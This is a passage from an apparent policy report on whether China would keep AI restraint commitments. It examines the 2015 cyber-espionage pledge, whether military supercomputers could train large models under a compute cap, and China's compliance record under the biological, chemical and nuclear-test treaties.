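In September 2015 Xi made President Barack Obama a promise that directly covered the security services. The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) records that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, if the purpose was to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. An article in War on the Rocks called this a joint affirmation because "agreement" was too formal a word.

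The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. Either country could still steal the plans of a fighter aircraft for its air force, but not the design of a solar panel for a manufacturer. The United States had long insisted on this distinction, and *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021) reports that no Chinese leader had accepted it before. Obama had some leverage because his Justice Department had charged five PLA officers with economic espionage in May 2014, and by August 2015 his officials were reportedly preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from stolen technology.

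The two governments also set up a regular dialogue on cybercrime. The Chinese participants were to include the MPS, the MSS, the justice ministry and the internet regulator, under a minister-level official. The list included no military body, although PLA units had done much of the hacking Obama was complaining about. Just before the summit, one long-time observer of China had concluded from conversations with PLA officers that no such deal was possible.

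In the months that followed, foreign companies saw far fewer break-ins. The best-known figures come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye. It reviewed the activity, from early 2013 to mid-2016, of 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. It identified 262 network break-ins, 182 in the United States and 80 across 25 other countries and territories. The number of active break-ins had fallen by 90% in two years, according to *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report carried by Fortune.

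But the fall had started in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi made the promise. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* reports more than 60 operations in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, around two dozen at about the time of the summit and a handful later. On those figures, well over half of the decline happened before the promise. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warned in *Cyber Week in Review* (2016) against treating FireEye's report as proof that the deal was working.

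The hacking also continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One had attacked chemical companies since mid-2014 without changing its tools. Another appeared to stop attacking American organisations but then used servers in the United States to break into networks in Taiwan, India and Japan. FireEye found no sign of the coordinated change one would expect if Xi had sent all the groups the same order.

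Many cases were also hard to classify. One group collected files on navigation software from an American technology company. Such software can guide a missile or a delivery van, and FireEye could not tell which use the hackers intended.

### From army units to the ministry's contractors

The people doing the hacking changed too. In February 2016 the American security company CrowdStrike told The Christian Science Monitor that it saw a "mission shift", with Xi giving the MSS and the MPS more power over digital operations. The PLA was meanwhile combining its cyber units in the new Strategic Support Force and preparing them for war. Kania wrote in The Strategist in 2018 that these units had probably turned away from commercial theft. She also suggested that some of the earlier theft had been moonlighting by army hackers, which Xi's anti-corruption campaign would have discouraged anyway.

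The MSS relied more on private contractors, who were harder to connect to the state. In 2017, American prosecutors charged people at one contractor, Boyusec in Guangzhou. Its alleged victims included Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble, an American maker of satellite navigation equipment. Prosecutors stressed that the stolen Trimble technology had no military application, which made the case one of the clearest apparent breaches of the promise.

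In March 2018 the Trump administration concluded, after an investigation it used to justify tariffs on Chinese goods, that China was still hacking American companies for commercial secrets. Kania was less sure. In *Careful what you wish for* (2018), published in The Strategist, she argued that few known intrusions since 2015 clearly broke the deal as written, and that most of the incidents the investigation described in detail were older. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Inside Cybersecurity that summer that "most people think" the deal was holding.

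That had become harder to maintain by the end of the year. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The following month American prosecutors charged two men who they said had worked with the MSS's Tianjin bureau to steal from more than 45 technology companies and from US government agencies. Later indictments named hackers working for MSS bureaus in Hainan and Hubei. Indictments are only accusations, and very few of these defendants have faced trial. One who did was Xu Yanjun, an MSS officer from Jiangsu whom Belgium extradited in 2018 and an American jury convicted in 2021 of plotting to steal aircraft engine technology.

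### Three readings of the same decline

The drop in attacks and the limited evidence of clear breaches before 2018 support the view that China kept its word for a time. Burke mentions the possibility that Xi saw the promise as a personal one to Obama that expired when Trump took office. If so, an AI promise between Trump and Xi could expire in January 2029.

Others think China evaded the promise by moving the work from army units to hackers who were harder to detect and easier to disown. That would also make the decline in hacking look larger than it was. Suppose that Chinese hackers broke into 60 companies a month in 2013 and that security firms detected 80% of the break-ins, or 48. The army then cut its share to 20, while MSS contractors added 30, of which the firms detected only 30%. Detected break-ins would fall to 25, a drop of almost half, although the actual number would have fallen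 only from 60 to 50, or about 17%.

But substitution probably doesn't explain the whole decline. If the real number had stayed at 60, the detection rate would have had to fall from 80% to 8% to produce FireEye's 90% drop. Security firms miss skilled hackers, but it is hard to believe they became ten times worse at finding them in two years.

The remaining explanation is that the promise did not cause the decline. FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's military reforms, the public exposure of Chinese hackers and pressure from the American government, and treated the promise as one event among many. The timing supports this explanation for 2014 and early 2015. It is weaker evidence for the later period, when the promise and the threat of sanctions coincided and nobody can separate their effects.

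The most likely account combines all three explanations. Exposure and army reform started the decline, the promise and the threat of sanctions probably helped keep the numbers low for a year or two, and the MSS then took over much of the work with more skilled hackers. Xi gave up something he was already reducing for his own reasons, much as he may have done when he committed to keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

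The PLA seems to have complied better than the MSS, even though the MSS was included in the dialogue and the PLA was not. The PLA largely abandoned commercial theft, while the MSS expanded into it. Including the relevant agency in talks therefore does not necessarily make it comply. It mattered more that Xi wanted the PLA to do something else and had no comparable new task for the MSS.

### Which AI limits would reach them

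A cap on frontier training would hardly affect the police, whose cameras and databases run on much smaller models. It could affect the MSS, because more capable models are more useful for hacking, but it would restrict only models that do not exist yet. Limits on particular uses would have more immediate effects.

| Limit | On the police | On the MSS |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on large training runs | Very little | Slower improvement in hacking tools |
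| Ban on publishing models that are good at hacking | None | Small, since the ministry could ask the developer for a copy |
| Ban on AI attacks against power or water systems | None | Direct |
| Human approval before an arrest or a break-in | Direct, but easy to satisfy on paper | Direct |
| Ban on predicting who will commit a crime | Direct | Some, in counter-intelligence |

The ban on attacking power and water systems would be the most useful to other countries, and it avoids one weakness of the 2015 promise. Burke points out that Obama and Xi never defined where commercial hacking ended and national security began, which left China free to treat technology with both civilian and military uses as a security matter. An attack that disables a power station's control system is easier to judge, because the victim does not need to know the attacker's motive. But both countries would have to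 give up an option their armed forces may want in a war, and a ban that applied only in peacetime would still allow hackers to gain access and wait.

Foreign governments have little to offer China in exchange for a ban on predictive policing, and Beijing would regard the request as interference in how it polices its own citizens. Any such ban would have to come from inside China, where the Ministry of Public Security would help to write it.

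Any promise about AI and hacking would also have to cover contractors. In 2015 China and the United States promised only not to "knowingly" support theft, and a ministry can easily avoid knowing about thefts by a company such as i-Soon, which allegedly stole data first and found a buyer later. A stricter agreement would hold each government responsible for attacks by any company that sells hacking services to its agencies, even if no official ordered them. The United States might hesitate to sign it because its agencies also buy from contractors.

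## Military-run supercomputers

If a restraint commitment capped training at civilian laboratories, the army might try to train a frontier model on its own machines. The obvious candidates are Tianhe and Sunway, two military-designed families of supercomputers. They are built for scientific simulation and train AI much more slowly than their reputation suggests. Civilian organisations also run most of the known sites, so a rule for civilian organisations might still cover them.

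### Tianhe and Sunway

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which answers to the Central Military Commission (CMC), designs the Tianhe machines. Early models relied on American chips, but the current generation uses the university's own MT-3000 processor. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a simulation study of the steel in nuclear reactors, reports that Tianhe-3 has more than 110,000 nodes (individual computers) and a peak speed of 1.6 exaflops (1.6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second). At the speed the study gives for one node, the machine would need about 139,000 nodes to reach that peak, so the published figures are rough. According to *Tianhe-3*, a reference page by the supercomputing specialist Glenn K. Lockwood, the machine is in Guangzhou and was upgraded in 2025, but the technical details are not public.

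The Jiangnan institute in Wuxi develops the Sunway processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Exascale Supercomputer with 19.2 Million Cores*. The newest machine, usually called New Sunway, has 107,520 nodes and a peak of 1.5 exaflops. Its chips are made with an old 14-nanometre process, The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* reports. Glenn K. Lockwood's *New Sunway* says the machine is "maybe" in Qingdao.

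### Who runs the centres and who uses them

Local governments and universities run the national supercomputing centres, which are public institutions. Tsinghua University operates the one in Wuxi. Lu Yutong, a professor at Sun Yat-sen University, directs those in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, according to Shenzhen Government Online (2026). NUDT may therefore design a machine that a civilian institution runs for outside customers.

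The earlier hypothetical licence for large training runs would therefore cover a run at a national centre, even for a military customer, but not a run on a machine that NUDT keeps on its own campus.

The centres seem to have military customers. *The alleged breach of China's National Supercomputing Center* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a hacker claimed to have stolen more than 10 petabytes of data from the centre in Tianjin, which has about 6,000 clients, including defence organisations. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, described samples that included radar test results and simulations of the damage weapons do to their targets. The theft is still an allegation, but the samples fit what the American government had said about these centres for years.

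### The American listings

American companies need a licence to export controlled goods to foreign organisations on the Entity List. The United States added the main Chinese supercomputing bodies to the list in three rounds.

| Year | Added to the list | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | NUDT; the centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | Suspected use of Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 in "nuclear explosive activities" |
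| 2019 | The Jiangnan institute; the computer maker Sugon and three related chip companies | Support for military modernisation; Sugon's military customers; a risk of similar activity by the chip companies |
| 2021 | The centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou; three chip organisations | Involvement in building supercomputers for military users or weapons programmes |

The first notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), says little about the nuclear activities. The second, the Bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), refers to simulating nuclear explosions and identifies the Jiangnan institute's owner as a research institute of the PLA's General Staff. Xi had abolished the General Staff three years earlier, so it is unclear which part of the PLA the Jiangnan institute answers to now.

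The 2019 notice adds that NUDT had kept buying goods under the name "Hunan Guofang Keji University", using four addresses that were not on the list. "Guofang keji" is Chinese for "defence technology". An AI agreement that relied on a list of named organisations could be evaded in the same way.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo mentioned nuclear and hypersonic weapons when she announced the third round of listings in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021). None of the three announcements gives training AI models as a reason.

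### Out of the public ranking, and back

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations, and participation is voluntary. China had submitted no new result of this kind since 2019, according to Jon Peddie Research (2026), while TechSpot (2026) dates its withdrawal to 2023 and attributes it to worsening relations with the United States. Beijing does not seem to have given an official reason. An entry names the site, the builder and the processor, which is much of the information American officials would need to draft another export ban.

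In June 2026 a Chinese machine returned to the top of the TOP500 list. LineShine, in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 exaflops using Chinese processors (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). Experts quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) thought the result showed China's wish for self-sufficiency more than its position in AI. The top ten did not change in November (TOP500, 2026), so Tianhe-3 and New Sunway are still missing from it, although either would probably qualify.

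A civilian university designed LineShine, though the United States listed the Shenzhen centre in 2021. LineShine is much better documented than the two machines with military roots, so it is a useful guide to what a large Chinese supercomputer can do with AI.

### Why scientific speed and AI speed differ

Scientific simulations usually store each number in 64 bits, because small errors can build up over millions of steps. Language models can work with much less precise numbers, of 16 or even 8 bits, and commercial AI chips have circuits designed to multiply these very quickly. A machine without such circuits gains less speed from lower precision. On TOP500's mixed-precision test, LineShine ran 3.6 times as fast as on the standard test, compared with 9.2 times for the American machine El Capitan and 24.4 times for a system owned by the Japanese company SoftBank.

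Memory is another difficulty. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters needs 16 terabytes before counting any intermediate results. A New Sunway node has 96 gigabytes, which *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021) calls relatively modest, so the model would have to be split across at least 167 nodes. Matching the 16-bit speed of a single Nvidia H100, a commercial AI chip from 2022, would take about 18 nodes, so work that stays inside one chip in a commercial cluster has to cross New Sunway's network.

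That network is not built for training AI models. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) describes the connections between groups of nodes as "oversubscribed" by 256 to 48. If every node in a group sends data outside the group at once, each gets less than a fifth of its normal rate. Training constantly creates this kind of traffic, because the nodes have to combine their results after every step. LineShine is better equipped. It has some very fast memory, and *CerebroSim* (2026), a brain-simulation project, measured links of up to 381 gigabytes a second between its nodes.

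Software is also a problem, because most AI developers use PyTorch, which works best on Nvidia chips. Glenn K. Lockwood notes that PyTorch needs an extra communication layer on LineShine because its version for ordinary processors lacks Nvidia's method of scheduling work. Engineers can solve such problems, but it takes time, and few people have experience with these machines.

Efficiency also tends to fall as a machine gets bigger. *Democratizing AI* (2025) trained language models on Frontier, an American scientific supercomputer, and got about 40% of the advertised speed with up to 4,096 processors, but 22% with 32,768.

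### How long a large run would take

The length of a training run is its total number of operations divided by the number of useful operations the machine performs each second. A machine that sustains 1.5 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second needs about 67 million seconds, or a little over two years, for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

Published measurements from the real machines are similar. *BaGuaLu*, a 2022 project, trained enormous models on the whole of New Sunway at just over one exaflop. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 exaflops on LineShine for a model that predicts the forces between atoms. That kind of model needs 32-bit numbers, so the figure probably understates what LineShine could do with a language model. TechRadar's *China unveils a CPU-only supercomputer capable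 of 1.54 exaflops* gives a higher rate for AI training. For comparison, xAI's Colossus cluster in Tennessee had a peak of about 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The last row of the table assumes Colossus would sustain a third of that.

| Machine | Basis | Useful operations a second | Time for 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Sunway | *BaGuaLu* | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | About 3 years |
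| LineShine | Zhou and colleagues | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.6 years |
| LineShine | TechRadar | 1.54 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 years |
| 6,144 commercial AI chips | *Democratizing AI* | 1.42 × 10¹⁸ | 2.2 years |
| Colossus, March 2025 | A third of peak | 6.7 × 10¹⁹ | 17 days |

No comparable figure for Tianhe-3 seems to be public. Its speed on scientific calculations is close to New Sunway's, so it is unlikely to train AI ten times as fast.

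Better software could shorten these times. New Sunway's processors have a combined 16-bit peak of about 5.9 exaflops, and *BaGuaLu* used roughly a sixth of it. At 40% of the peak, which would be a very good result on such a network, the run would take 16 months. It would occupy the whole machine, so the owners would have to turn away everyone who needs it for simulations, including weapons designers. A developer also needs computing power for experiments and failed attempts, which the table leaves out. A two-year run that began now would end in early 2029, and Colossus could have trained a model of the same size in under three weeks in 2025.

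A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is high, however. DeepSeek's V3, the model that made the company famous in early 2025, took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, judging by its published size and training data. At *BaGuaLu*'s rate, New Sunway could perform that many in 38 days. The army could therefore plausibly use one of these machines to train a respectable model, somewhat behind the frontier, without coming near a cap of 10²⁶. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of operations, so a model trained this way in 2028 would be better than one trained now.

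### Borrowing a civilian cluster

For anything larger, the army would do better to use commercial machines. China's total AI computing capacity was 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, according to industry ministry figures in ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). If the ministry counts 16-bit operations, as is usual, New Sunway accounts for about 0.3% of that. A twentieth of the national total, running at a third of its peak, could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month if the chips were close enough together to work as one machine.

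Such clusters are becoming available. In October 2026 Sugon displayed its Sugon 8000, a system for more than 100,000 Chinese AI cards (Wang and Ma, 2026, *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*). It is meant for scientific computing and large-model training, and universities, companies and individuals will be able to use it over a national network. The report does not give its speed. If each card sustained 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is only a guess, 100,000 of them would finish the run in under four months. According to the 2019 American notice, Sugon has publicly acknowledged military customers for its earlier machines, so the army is probably interested in this one too.

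The PLA already seeks computing time from outside suppliers. In July 2024, according to McFaul and Bresnick, one unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer cluster, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. LineShine, with 13.8 million cores, could supply that in about 44 minutes. Even if "core hours" meant hours on a whole A100, which is unlikely, the order would total about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations at a typical efficiency, less than a twentieth of a 10²⁶-operation run. The unit probably wanted the time for simulations or modest AI experiments.

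There is no good public evidence of a newer military data centre large enough to train a frontier model. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, but many small purchases by separate units don't amount to one large cluster. Whether foreigners could find a secret site is a separate question.

Chinese civilian officials might not find a military-run supercomputer either. In September 2026 the industry ministry announced that it had achieved "integrated, coordinated monitoring" of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The ministry could use this system to enforce a compute cap on the national centres and Sugon's cluster, but it has no authority to make an army institute report its machines.

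### What the army could do with them

Tianhe and Sunway are best at simulation, which a cap on AI training would not affect. They can model explosions, airflow around a missile or radar reflections, and the results can serve as training data for small, specialised models.

These supercomputers can also run models trained elsewhere. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026) describes running language models on Tianhe's MT-3000 chips. The main constraint is how fast a chip can read from memory, because a standard language model reads all its parameters for every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. A New Sunway node reads about 307 gigabytes a second, so a model with 14 billion parameters, which takes up 28 gigabytes in 16-bit form, could generate at most 11 tokens a second for one user. That is slow for a conversation, but more than 100,000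 nodes could each run a copy, which would be enough to translate or sort a very large collection of intercepted messages overnight.

The military-run supercomputers that outsiders know about could not train a model to match the best American or Chinese ones in any useful time. If Beijing capped large training runs at civilian laboratories and cloud companies and enforced the cap, the army could not make up the loss with these machines. It would have to build a large AI cluster of its own or get an exemption to use a civilian one. An exemption would be quicker and would need only Xi's approval.

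## China's record under the biological, chemical and nuclear-test treaties

China has accepted limits on its military programmes before. It belongs to the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and it has signed the one that bans nuclear test explosions. Each applies to China as a state, so the PLA has no exemption like the one in civilian AI law. Outsiders can check compliance with some of these treaties much better than with others, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether the PLA complies better when it is monitored.

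| Treaty | China's position | Outside checks | Main American complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Member since 1984 | None; members exchange yearly declarations | An undeclared past programme; military research on toxins |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Member since 1997, when it took effect | Declarations and inspections | Research on drugs that could incapacitate people |
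| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Signed in 1996, never ratified; not yet in force | A worldwide network of sensors; no inspections yet | Small, hidden tests at Lop Nur |

### Where the accusations come from

Most formal accusations against China appear in the State Department's annual report on compliance with arms agreements. American law requires the report by 15 April each year (PolicyRisk, *Annual Report to Congress*, 2026), but the newest public edition seems to be from April 2025. Intelligence agencies supply the facts, the department writes the text, and the director of national intelligence has to agree to it (U.S. State Department, 2024). The report therefore draws on evidence that outsiders do not see, but it comes from the government of China's main rival.

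*The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, from the Federation of American Scientists, criticizes the 2020 edition of the department's compliance report for offering little evidence at a time when the Trump administration was leaving several arms agreements. The report's coverage also changes from year to year. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the 2018 edition discussed only Russia under the biological convention, and the 2019 edition added profiles of other countries. The department presumably changed what it published, since China's laboratories are unlikely to have changed that much in a year.

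American intelligence on China has also been wrong. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none.

### Biological weapons: declarations that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. A military laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. No international body inspects laboratories to verify compliance.

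China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, bans biological weapons for everyone. But it leaves regulation of the PLA's biosafety activities to the Central Military Commission (CMC), which must follow the law's principles. The Data Security Law has a similar arrangement. The defence ministry helps to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention, so the army takes part, but under the military's own rules.

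Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1987 to exchange yearly declarations on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Only a little over 110 of the 186 members sent one in 2024, according to the U.S. State Department (2025). China has sent one every year since 1989, a better record than most, but American officials object to what its declarations leave out.

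China is assessed to have had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, with production at two plants, in Beijing and Lingbao. It reportedly made weapons from ricin, botulinum toxin and the bacteria that cause anthrax, cholera, plague and tularemia. China has never declared the two plants or admitted having such a programme.

China did not violate the convention by producing these agents before it joined in 1984, but a programme that lasted until the late 1980s would have continued for several years after that. The published text dates production at the two plants to before 1972 and gives no details about the later years. It also states that China signed the convention in 1972, although the signatory was the government in Taiwan. This error does not disprove the finding, but it suggests careless drafting.

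Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, gave the finding some outside support in his 1999 memoir *Biohazard*. He wrote that Soviet satellites had spotted what looked like a biological weapons plant near China's nuclear test site, and that Soviet analysts blamed an accident there for two outbreaks of haemorrhagic fever in the late 1980s. His account is second-hand intelligence from another of China's rivals, and such fevers also occur naturally in that region.

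The State Department's other historical finding is less an accusation than an admission that the department lacks the information to determine whether China destroyed what it had. China could not easily prove that it destroyed stocks it says never existed, but if they did exist, it could have declared them decades ago and let others visit the plants.

The finding about current work is that Chinese military medical institutions study marine toxins and that China's declarations do not mention this research. The published text names no laboratory, toxin or experiment, so independent scientists cannot assess the finding. Even with those details, they might disagree about the research's purpose, because developing an antidote to a shellfish poison and developing a weapon from it both require knowing how much kills a mouse. The department concludes that Russia and North Korea are violating the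 convention but, reflecting this uncertainty, says only that China's work "raises concern".

China denies ever having had biological weapons and supports adding an inspection system to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected a draft in 2001, after more than six years of negotiations, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch violators and feared that inspections would expose its own biodefence and commercial secrets. China's support is some evidence that it does not always avoid inspection. But China risks little by supporting inspections while the United States blocks them, and nobody knows whether the PLA would have opened its laboratories.

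### Chemical weapons: inspectors at declared sites

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare past weapons programmes and many industrial plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body, inspects the declared sites regardless of who owns them. In China, an office in the industry ministry coordinates the declarations, and State Council regulations from 1995 control the relevant chemicals.

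China declared no chemical weapons stockpile, but it did declare former production sites, usually put at two, which had made mustard gas and lewisite. It thus admitted to a past chemical programme but denied having had a biological one. The prospect of inspection may make China more honest, since only the chemical treaty has inspectors, or China may never have had a biological programme to declare. In the early 2000s American officials suspected that the chemical declaration was incomplete too.

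OPCW teams have carried out several hundred inspections in China, mainly at commercial plants and at sites that hold old Japanese chemical weapons. Two PLA laboratories, one at an institute of chemical defence and one at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, have qualified to analyse samples for the OPCW. To stay qualified, they have to identify unknown chemicals in regular OPCW tests. Chinese military scientists have therefore worked to an international body's standards for years, although the tests do not show what else their institutes do.

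The convention also lets any member demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, including at a military base. The OPCW's executive council can stop it only with a three-quarters vote. No member has ever used this right. American officials may not have demanded an inspection in China because they lack evidence they are willing to show, or because they do not want China to demand one at an American base.

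The current dispute is about drugs that act on the central nervous system, known as pharmaceutical-based agents. In 2002, Russian forces pumped one, apparently based on fentanyl, into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and it killed more than 120 hostages. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and its members long disagreed about whether that includes such drugs. In December 2021 they voted 85 to 10, with China against, that spraying these drugs for law enforcement is inconsistent with the treaty.

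At the OPCW's annual conference in November 2024, the State Department raised concerns about China's interest in these agents and in toxins. The concern is again that the research might have a forbidden purpose. The department has made firmer findings against other countries. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria as the countries that the United States said had failed to uphold the convention.

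China also has its own reason to want the Chemical Weapons Convention to work, because the treaty obliges Japan to pay for destroying the chemical weapons its army left in China in 1945. Japan puts the number of shells in the hundreds of thousands, and China has put it at up to two million. In 2003, construction workers in Qiqihar dug up drums of mustard gas that killed one person and injured more than 40. The OPCW checks the destruction work, which missed deadlines in 2007, 2012 and 2022. Leaving the convention, or discrediting its inspectors, would weaken China's claim against Japan.

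### The halt in nuclear testing

China carried out its last acknowledged nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and declared a halt the next day. It signed the test-ban treaty that September. The State Council later sent the treaty to the legislature, which has not ratified it. The United States Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. The treaty needs nine more ratifications to take effect, including those of China and the United States, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna preparing to enforce it.

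China's promise not to test nuclear weapons depends on the PLA, which runs the test site at Lop Nur in Xinjiang. An order from the Central Military Commission is enough to stop the tests, and apparently has stopped any large ones.

The CTBTO already operates 307 of a planned 337 monitoring facilities, which detect ground vibrations, sound waves in the sea and air, and radioactive particles. China agreed to host 11 stations and a laboratory, but the organisation certified the first of them only in December 2016, 20 years after China signed the treaty. Stations in neighbouring countries also monitor the Lop Nur test site, so China could not have hidden a large test by delaying its own stations.

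The United States has suspected China of conducting small nuclear tests at Lop Nur for several years. In 2019 the State Department reported that China had "probably" carried out several nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments the year before. *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020) covers the next edition of the report and includes China's reply that it remained committed to the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*, the edition covering 2020 made a firm finding that Russia's experiments had broken the American "zero-yield" standard. The 2025 edition reported no new problem for 2024 but repeated the general concern about China and Russia.

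### The tremor of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the nuclear test-ban treaty.

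Eleven days later DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than an explosion. Ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 measured from 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), an earthquake education group in California. The smallest of those shook the ground about 140 times as hard as the 2020 event.

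The CTBTO first said, on 6 February, that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion at that time. On 17 February its head, Robert Floyd, added that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. The network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. These events were far below that, so their cause could not be determined from its data alone.

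Stone (2026) explains in *Can it Be An Earthquake?* that two closely spaced tremors can come from an explosion and the later collapse of the cavity it leaves, or from ordinary earthquakes. The coordinates Floyd gave are nearly 60 kilometres apart, which does not fit an explosion and a collapse in the same hole. But the estimated location of such a faint event can be badly wrong, so the distance is only weak evidence against a test.

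Independent seismologists are cautious. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, found the same signal and noticed that its compression waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as in an explosion. Earthquakes can also show that pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded them. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes Ben Dando, who leads NORSAR's verification work, as saying he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence".

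In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, the seismologist Ivan Kitov (2026) searched the network's data again with a more sensitive method, which compares each faint signal with recordings of known events nearby. He found 30 small events in the region over three days, nearly all of them missing from the official bulletin. Twenty occurred between 06:00 and 15:00 Greenwich time, which suggested to him that most were mine blasts or other industrial activity. The alleged test, at 09:18, fell within those hours. He did not identify any of the 30 as a nuclear test. A computer produced the list, so an analyst would still have to review it.

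Satellite images also do not settle whether China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the site's northern tunnels from March 2020 with images from three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They point out that China could have used another part of the site. Imagery from other years shows new tunnels and drilling rigs. Renny Babiarz, an analyst quoted by Stone, thinks that two recently dug shafts are "most likely" for tests that produce a nuclear yield.

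### How much a cavity can hide

American officials say China hid the test by "decoupling" it, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. Dando estimated that a magnitude of 2.75 would normally correspond to perhaps tens of tons. According to a 2012 study by the American National Academies that Liang cites, a cavity in hard rock reduces the apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40, so if the signal looked like 20 tons, the real explosion could have been 400 to 800 tons. In salt, where the largest reduction on record is a factor of 70, it could have been 1,400 tons.

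The sources disagree about which figure applies. Rodgers and Bermudez call Lop Nur well suited to decoupling because it is on a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock. The lower factors are probably the better guide. Kitov estimates that China would need a cavity about 20 metres in radius to hide one kiloton. Digging it would mean removing some 33,500 cubic metres of material without attracting attention. Radioactive gas can also escape through cracks in hard rock, and no public account of the 2020 event reports such a leak.

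A hidden test of this size could still be useful. China has conducted 45 acknowledged tests, and the United States more than a thousand. The National Academies judged that explosions between 100 tons and one kiloton could help improve a warhead's design, and that smaller ones could help make it safe against accidents. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production.

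### China's reply and what has happened since

China calls the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before he accused China. On 11 February, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited the CTBTO's first statement that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion. Li spoke six days before Floyd reported the two tremors, and the first statement had not ruled out a test too small for the network to identify.

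The American accusation may be true even though its timing looks political. The delay of more than five years is still odd. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that analysts may have learned what a muffled test looks like from American experiments with conventional explosives between 2021 and 2023. The Redwood group guesses that AI has helped analysts reinterpret old recordings. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the government had other intelligence. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear forces at the Carnegie Endowment, takes the claim seriously because it may rest on secret evidence and fits the activity at Lop Nur. No other government had confirmed the accusation when PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) appeared in mid-February.

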